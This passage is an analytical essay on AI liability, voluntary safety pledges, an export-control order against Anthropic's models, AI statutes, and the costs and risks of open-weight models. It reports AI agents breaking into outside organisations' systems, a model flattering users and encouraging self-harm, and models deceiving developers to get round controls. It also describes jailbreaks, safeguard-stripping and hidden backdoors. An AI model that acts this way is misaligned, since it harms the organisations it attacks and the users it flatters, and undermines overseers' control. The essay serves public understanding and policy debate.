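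To reduce the problem, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when a small accident shows that a company came close to causing a large one, so that it pays for the risk before a disaster happens. Governments could also require AI developers to buy insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to inspect their safeguards. Congress required nuclear reactor owners to buy insurance in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also limits what they have to pay after an accident. But compulsory insurance would need a new law specifically for AI developers, so someone who wants liability to cover catastrophes can't also insist that existing law is enough.

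With open weights, there may also be nobody to sue. For example, a company might release a model, a stranger might remove its safeguards and post the altered version online, and somebody else might use that version to make a poison. The poisoner may have no money, and the stranger may be anonymous. The company can argue that someone else changed its product, since American product-liability law generally covers only goods that reach the user without substantial change. A court might still hold the company responsible if the company should have foreseen the alteration, but few courts have considered this question for AI models.

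Existing law also fits badly when a developer's own agents do the damage. The main federal hacking law punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to break into Hugging Face. A victim could still sue for negligence, but only after finding out about the break-in, and Anthropic took about three months to notice that one of its models had broken into another organisation. A duty to report incidents would therefore make liability more effective, and it would leave developers free to choose how they build their models.

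The accelerationists' position is therefore quite strong for ordinary fraud, discrimination and defective products. The police or a regulator can usually identify whoever used the AI, and the damage is small enough for that person or company to pay. The position is weakest for disasters, accidents inside AI companies and altered models.

### What voluntary promises have achieved

Companies can also promise to be careful, and they can update or withdraw a promise much faster than Congress can amend a law. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause the development of more dangerous models if it couldn't make them safe enough, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

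Anthropic's reasoning is defensible, because a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when their rivals are close, and the new policy doesn't require a pause in that situation. Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026, so a company may still show restraint after withdrawing a promise to do so, but the public can't count on it.

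The federal government's testing programme is also voluntary. Under the June executive order, a developer can ask whether a model's hacking abilities are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

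Officials had finished the detailed framework by early August but had not published it by 10 September. Companies don't have to release the results or say whether they took part, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that much of the industry doesn't know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them, but a much weaker one for keeping the public from knowing which companies took part.

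The programme also has large gaps. It covers top closed models from American developers but exempts open ones, according to people familiar with it cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The government's access also depends on a planned release, and OpenAI didn't intend to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so the programme might never have reached it.

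On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development"). The companies agreed to maintain internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could still be useful, especially one who can publish unfavorable findings and doesn't depend on the company for future work.

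Public promises have some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague.

### What happened to Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government got a leading AI model withdrawn worldwide without using any law written for AI. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

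At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported from a copy of the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

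That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, reported that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including several of its own older models and Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from China's Moonshot. If so, the order did little to restrict access to this capability.

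Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and didn't need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The government did not publish its reasons when it issued the order, so outsiders could not compare its evaluation with Anthropic's tests.

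On 26 June the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick wrote in his second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company had promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. These commitments may be good, but no statute required them, and Anthropic was negotiating while its best models were unavailable.

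The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about exports that might help the military intelligence of certain countries, such as China and Russia, but he restricted access for people from every country. He also treated a reply from a model on Anthropic's own computers as an export of the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

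The department could reply that a foreign company might use its access to copy a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the same regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program doesn't count as exporting it, even though a skilled person could work backwards from it to the source code. The essay concludes that the order's legal support was "novel and uncertain". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

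Trump's order of 2 June stated that its section on testing did not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model, but ten days later his administration required a licence. The two orders didn't formally conflict, because the first left the government's other powers intact, but a developer could hardly have predicted the second from the first. A person close to Anthropic even told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Kessler has since said that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route, a threat that makes the testing programme more effective but less voluntary.

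A government may sometimes need to act within hours. David Sacks, quoted by InfoQ (2026), said the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible. A statute could allow emergency orders while requiring written reasons, a time limit and a quick appeal to a judge. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions that such a law would have settled in advance, including what evidence he needed and how a company could get an order lifted. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026) also asked whether other models had the same capability. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

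In this case the lack of a suitable law left a developer with less protection, because officials used a power meant for something else and didn't have to justify it first. This contradicts the usual accelerationist assumption that fewer AI laws mean more freedom for developers. Anyone who wants companies to build quickly has good reason to want clear limits on when the government can stop them.

### What AI laws require of developers

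The laws that apply specifically to AI developers are narrower than people often suggest when arguing about them. The table compares three of these laws, and the thresholds in its second column refer to the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety plan and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
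| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers above similar computing and revenue thresholds | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties usually apply above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data; above the higher threshold, also assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

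None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. SB 53 mostly makes a company's own safety plan legally binding, so a developer that ignores its plan can be fined. But the developer can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change.

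SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. When a developer loses control of a model, the law counts this as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to report any serious break-in by their own AI agents.

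The fines differ much more than the duties. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU but only $1 million in California, which is about half an hour's revenue. Bad publicity would probably worry such a company more than California's fine. European rules are more demanding and reach many smaller developers, so accelerationists have a better case against them than against California's. But the state laws are too light to support the claim that rules on frontier developers would cripple the industry.

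Lawmakers in other states have taken up the subject, with SB 315 in Illinois and HB 286 in Utah. The Utah bill, written by the Republican Doug Fiefia, used the same thresholds as California and would have required large developers to publish safety plans, prepare child-protection plans for popular chatbots and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in Utah's Senate. Because it closely matched rules large developers already had to follow in California, it would have added little to the patchwork of state laws the administration says it wants to avoid.

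### The fight over pre-emption

After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the Trump administration tried to achieve some of the same result without Congress. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

A president can challenge a state law in court but can't repeal it, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has consistently argued, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict, and EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this. Lawsuits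 can still put pressure on a state. Colorado rewrote its law after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, before a court had ruled on either case.

The CCIA's main economic argument for pre-emption is that it would save the federal government an estimated $600 billion. That estimate depends on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. Even if the CCIA is right about both, the estimate has little bearing on rules for frontier developers, because a dentist in Sacramento is unlikely to put off buying AI software because SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a safety plan.

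In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, and enforce their general laws.

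On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the bill into a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York would probably lose its 72-hour deadline under the original bill but could keep it under the new version. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted the changes. The new version would also require audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors.

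Companies object that a federal floor leaves them with different rules in different states. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, answers that Congress could match the strongest state protections, so states would have less reason to add their own. The largest developers could also follow the strictest state's rules everywhere at little cost to themselves. A single national standard would help small companies more, but neither version of the FRONTIER Act would create one, because both leave states free to regulate the use of AI. The bill would settle which government supervises a few large developers, but the conflicts Schruers described would mostly remain.

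The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still lack the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so a federal law will need some Republican support and probably Trump's signature. Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

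Schruers, Butler and Fiefia debated the question on 1 December, and none was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Fiefia wants states to keep the power to regulate fraud, deepfakes and children's safety while the federal government handles catastrophic risks. He also criticised a proposal in Congress to override state AI laws for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI". Fiefia, who unseated a state senator of his own party in June, plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session.

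## What does the public gain when weights are released?

Lawmakers considering duties that only closed developers can fulfil need to know what people would lose without open weights. Supporters of open release say it makes AI cheaper, gives users more control, reaches people whom closed developers neglect, and lets outsiders find faults. The evidence is strongest on prices and research.

### Price

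Anyone with enough computing power can host an open-weight model and charge people to use it. In 2025, 16 companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price. The companies hosting DeepSeek's model hadn't paid to train it and couldn't stop others from hosting it, so a host that charged far more than its computing costs risked losing customers.

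*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) takes its examples from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Sellers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. In the summer of 2025, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens and closed models cost $1.86. The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on a test of graduate-level science. Open developers took 27 weeks to match the best closed model on that test in early 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

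Competition between hosts probably explains only part of the price difference. Some closed models are very large and expensive to run, and the study has no figures for their running costs. Among open models, the correlation between price and the number of hosts was -0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation in price.

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users could save if they all switched from a closed model to an open one whenever the open one was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests at about a tenth of the price. Switching would have cut average prices by about 70%, saving $24.8 billion a year if the rest of the world market resembles OpenRouter.

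The $24.8 billion was not necessarily wasted. The benchmarks consist largely of exam questions and programming puzzles, but many customers want a model for long tasks, where closed models have a bigger lead. In a 2026 comparison by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, a closed model scored 83.4% on a demanding test of such tasks and the best open one scored 67.9%, according to Carey in *Mozilla Report*. The estimate also leaves out the cost of switching, as Nagle acknowledges in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* Most of the savings would be a transfer from AI companies to their customers.

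Actual savings were much smaller. Without open models, their users would have paid another $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, or 1 to 3.5% of the market, for closed models that were at least as good. The real benefit may be larger, because this estimate assumes that closed developers wouldn't have raised their prices without competition from open models, and it excludes models that people run on their own computers.

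Since then, customers have moved a lot of work to open models. Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* gives new OpenRouter figures from the consultancy Capgemini. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers a similar service for businesses, and Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reports data from the software company Databricks.

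| Service and date | Open models' share of tokens | Share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| OpenRouter, September 2026 | 72% | 27% | Marchandon |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| Databricks, July 2026 | 7.3% | Not given | Blake |
| Databricks, November 2026 | 30.9% | Not given | Blake |

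(Vercel and Databricks both signed the July letter supporting open weights. So did the Linux Foundation, where Nagle is chief economist.)

Token counts exaggerate how many organisations have switched, because a few heavy users can account for most of the traffic. In June only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running an open model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Prices per token also exaggerate the savings, since open models tend to write more and may need more attempts. The research firm Gartner estimates that a task costs five or six times less on an open model than on a frontier one, although the price per token can be 20 times lower (HeadTopics' *Gartner Predicts Open-Weight Models Will Handle 90% of Enterprise AI Workflows*).

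A fivefold saving still matters to a company with a large bill. Tinder's AI spending rose from about $1 million a year in January 2026 to $10 million in July, and it has begun sending some requests to open models. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year. Both examples come from a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). On some work there is no reason to pay more. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares 26 models on a security benchmark. With a generous limit on the length of each attempt, an open model got the highest score, and its whole run cost $2.

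Open competition has had less effect on the price of the best closed models. In July 2026 Anthropic received 65% of the spending on Vercel's service while supplying 30% of the tokens, and its average price per token rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times everyone else's. But Anthropic warned investors that customers might move to cheaper models, including open ones.

### Control

A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone. Nagle says some managers wrongly fear that an open model would make their private data public. Customers who use an open model through a service such as OpenRouter get the lower price but still send their data to somebody else's computers.

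Running a model without an outside host is becoming more practical. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, runs on two of Apple's high-end desktop computers. Two such computers might be enough for a small office, but a company with thousands of users would need far more hardware, usually from one of a few large suppliers.

Users can also keep the same version for as long as they like. Closed developers change and retire their models, so a hospital that has tested one for a particular job may have to repeat its tests on another. The government order that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could not have removed an open model from computers that already held a copy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, values open models partly because they make it harder for governments to interfere with access to information.

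The drawback of releasing weights is that the developer can't correct a fault for everyone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the host of a closed model can update it for all customers at once, but users of an open model have to choose to install the new version. Employees of Z.ai, which releases open models, helped write the paper.

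Open weights also reduce lock-in, though people disagree about how serious that problem is. Vercel's customers can switch between models, including closed ones, by changing a line of code. Nagle replies that companies build so much around a particular model that moving to another is expensive. Open weights help most with a simpler move, keeping the same model but changing the host.

Many developers like open models but don't rely on them yet. In Mozilla's survey, 79% used them, but only 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. The firm that ran the survey blamed a lack of tools and support.

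### Access

There is much less evidence that open weights help small firms and poorer countries. The software platform GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and reported a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), GitHub attributed that surge indirectly to open AI tools. The paper finds few specific studies of the economic effects. GitHub's count doesn't show what the projects achieved, or whether their developers could have managed with a cheap closed model.

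Individual cases show how released weights can benefit the public. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, trained Meta's Llama further in Swahili to help its messaging service answer questions from pregnant women and new mothers. The charity didn't have to wait for a closed developer to take an interest, though one might eventually have served these women just as well.

Small companies seem to be almost as likely as large ones to use open models, since Mozilla found that deployment rates barely rise with company size. Universities benefit most clearly when open models let them do research they otherwise couldn't.

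### Research and the "many eyes" argument

A researcher who uses a closed model can normally see only its inputs and outputs. With the weights, the researcher can also record the model's internal activity, alter it, and see how the answers change.

Andy Arditi and colleagues used this access in 2024 to study refusal in 13 open chat models. They compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found that one pattern largely determined whether a model refused. Removing it mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This helps explain why refusal training is fragile.

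In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to calculate odd strings of characters that would get a harmful request past a model's training. The same strings worked on closed models, including ChatGPT, so research on open weights exposed a weakness in products whose weights were private. Both studies could also help attackers, a risk covered in the next section.

Supporters of open release also claim that public scrutiny makes models safer, as it does for open-source software. Programmers often quote Eric Raymond's line, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", but this is only partly true even of software. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long, and traced the delay to a back door hidden in xz, a widely used compression program. Many people could have read the program's code, but Freund was alerted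 to the problem by the slow logins, and could then use the code to find the cause.

If thousands of people study a model's weights, some will notice strange behaviour, but they can rarely trace it to a cause or confirm that nothing else is wrong. Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone training certain simple kinds of model can hide a back door that no practical test would detect, even with access to the weights and training data. The proof doesn't cover today's language models, but it shows that publishing a model's weights doesn't always reveal what is in it.

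Andreessen told the Senate in 2023 that recent advances had solved the problem of AI's opacity. That was false then and still is. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, have made real progress. In 2025 Anthropic's team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, and found that one part of the model estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. The model's own explanation was that it carried the one, as taught in school. But the team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The same year, Google DeepMind researchers reported that a leading interpretability technique was worse than a much simpler one at spotting harmful requests. And when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI had all of their weights, but investigators learned what had happened mainly from the agents' messages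 and written reasoning.

Released weights let outsiders test a model without its developer's filters, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version, and check some of the developer's claims. For other questions, they also need the training data. From the weights alone, outsiders can't tell where a model picked up a false belief, and they can find only hints about whether it saw the answers to a test in training. To find out how the model would behave if the developer had left out some of the data, researchers would have to train it again, which takes the data, the code and a lot of computing power. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and its OLMoTrace tool can find passages in that data that match a model's answer word for word. Most companies that release weights don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't study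 their models this way.

### Who pays for free models

The competition that lowers prices also makes it hard for developers to recover the cost of training. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue, and some of that revenue goes to companies that host the models but didn't train them. Developers therefore need a reason other than revenue to give their models away.

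Nvidia and the cloud companies can make their money on hardware instead. The Chinese government encourages open release as national policy. A company with a second-rate model may also give it away to take business from the leaders, since it wouldn't have sold much access anyway. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a developer earns more by keeping its technology closed once the quality passes a threshold. A closed model is worth less when a rival's is better, so a company that falls behind has more reason to release its model openly.

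Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs to the developer. They think companies accept the loss because they can improve their next model using what they learn from people who adapt the current one. But they assume that companies chose the degree of openness that was best for them, and attribute the rest of the cost to expected future gains, so their method can't distinguish a wise investment from a mistake.

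Meta's history shows how quickly a company's policy can change. It began giving away its Llama models in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg explained in 2024 that this cost Meta little because selling access to AI wasn't its business. He also said he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in 2025, and Meta then spent heavily to catch up. In April 2026 it launched its next major model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights.

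Meta still releases some models openly, however. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August. In October it launched Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, and three days later it released Muse Spark Open. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either of the October models. The company now keeps its best model closed and gives away others, which is roughly what *Open Sourcing GPTs* would predict, though Zuckerberg had also said in 2025 that safety would require more care about what to release. If other developers do the same, the public will still get free models, but not the best ones.

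Some open developers may be able to charge more. On Vercel's service, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 sold at more than 11 times DeepSeek's price per token, and customers still used them for a lot of work. Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so customers may have paid less. Higher prices would make it easier for developers to keep releasing models without help from chip sales or the state, but they would also reduce the savings that make open models attractive.

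People would keep the models that are already public even if every company stopped releasing new ones. Those models would soon fall behind the closed ones, though, and governments would have to decide whether to pay for replacements. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the model Apertus in 2025, along with its code and the means to reconstruct its training data. Its larger version has 70 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as Muse Spark Open.

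## How much danger does releasing weights add?

Both the benefits of open weights and most of the danger come from developers giving up control of their models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched back to the previous version. That August it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were later downloading more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a better version, but it couldn't take back the copies people had downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* to show why mistakes with open weights are so hard to correct.

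### What a developer can no longer do

People who download a model can run it without its developer's filters or monitoring, even if the developer publishes a filter alongside the weights, and they can train away its refusals. Casper and colleagues say that people have already altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. GLM-5.3, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, could still do most of its normal work after Anthropic's researchers weakened its refusals, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

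Closed models have weak safeguards too, as the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 showed, but Anthropic could repair that one for every user at once. People who like a fault in an open model can simply keep the old version. (A thief who stole a closed model's weights would cause the same loss of control.)

Developers of open models therefore need to find problems before release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is not long, and more testing would help only up to a point. Machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

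### Marginal risk

None of this shows how much harm a particular release will do. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if a search engine finds the same explanation. In their 2024 paper "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for judging an open model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. The framework has six steps, which are easiest to follow with an example.

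In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a research collection from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported a test of GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Firefox's programmers publish security fixes in its public code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom. Here, criminals with moderate skills want to break into people's computers before the update arrives.
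2. Estimate the risk without open models. Experts could already work out a flaw from its fix, but there are few of them and their time is expensive. A closed model might also do it if its safeguards failed.
3. List the existing defences, such as automatic updates and security software.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Epoch AI's result is good evidence that the work has become cheap, though it would be more useful next to the cost of hiring a person.
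5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Browser makers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Epoch AI's researchers may be better at using the model than most criminals, and a successful test doesn't mean that criminals have done the same.

The marginal risk from this threat looks real, but browser makers could reduce much of it by delivering updates faster. In 2024, when open models were far weaker, Kapoor and his co-authors were less worried about their effect on software flaws. They were more worried about fake sexual images of real people, a problem they found open models had already made worse. The framework can therefore count against releasing a model, though some of its critics suppose it is just a way of excusing every release.

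However, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, points out that many small additions to risk can accumulate. Suppose ten models are released one after another, and each raises the existing risk of some attack by 2%. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds only 2%. After the tenth release, the risk is about 22% higher than at the start (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22), although no single decision looked dangerous.

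The calculation assumes that each release gives attackers something new. If ten companies release nearly identical models in the same month, the last nine add very little. A sensible assessment would therefore compare each new model with the latest alternatives and with what was available at a fixed date, say two years earlier. A developer can use the first comparison to see what difference its own decision makes, and a government can use the second to see the combined effect of all the releases since that date.

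Deciding what counts as already available is also a problem. If a closed model can write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) but its developer blocks most requests for one, an open model with the same ability adds a lot for people who couldn't get past the block but hardly anything for those who could. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

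### How long defenders have

So far the most capable models have nearly always been closed, and open ones have matched them some months later. During those months, developers can restrict who uses a closed model's dangerous abilities, and hospitals, banks and software companies can prepare for them. Once an open model has the same abilities, nobody can restrict who uses them.

Epoch AI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. It found that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, a gap of 8 points. Its earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months. The scores are uncertain. For example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, but its true score could plausibly be from 148 to 159. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had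 already scored 153.5 in November 2025.

Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are, since developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If so, the general lag could be closer to eight months. But some of the private tests may have used poorly configured copies of open models, which would exaggerate the gap.

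An average over mathematics, science and programming is a poor measure of any one danger, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking separately in July 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that usually require ten years' experience in security. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. A complete attack took 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

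The estimate comes from two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gives less weight to results from its simulated networks because it has only a few of these networks. It also made no special effort to get the best results from the open models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter. AISI warned that it could not use these figures to predict how quickly open models would match the big improvements in hacking that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought in April.

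The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same open model with its own methods. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimates that the model is as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months before it. The table compares these estimates with Epoch AI's.

| Source | Ability | How far open models were behind |
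|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates in the table come from different tests and different models, so they don't establish a trend. But all are under a year, and most are around half a year. Many organisations take longer than that to replace vulnerable equipment. Defenders may also have less time than the estimates indicate, because many never get access to the newest closed models, and Anthropic and OpenAI offer the closed models they think most dangerous only to selected customers.

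### Biology

The greatest fear about open weights is that a released model will help someone with little training make a biological weapon. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed people with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. But those were all written tests, and making a virus also takes practical skill.

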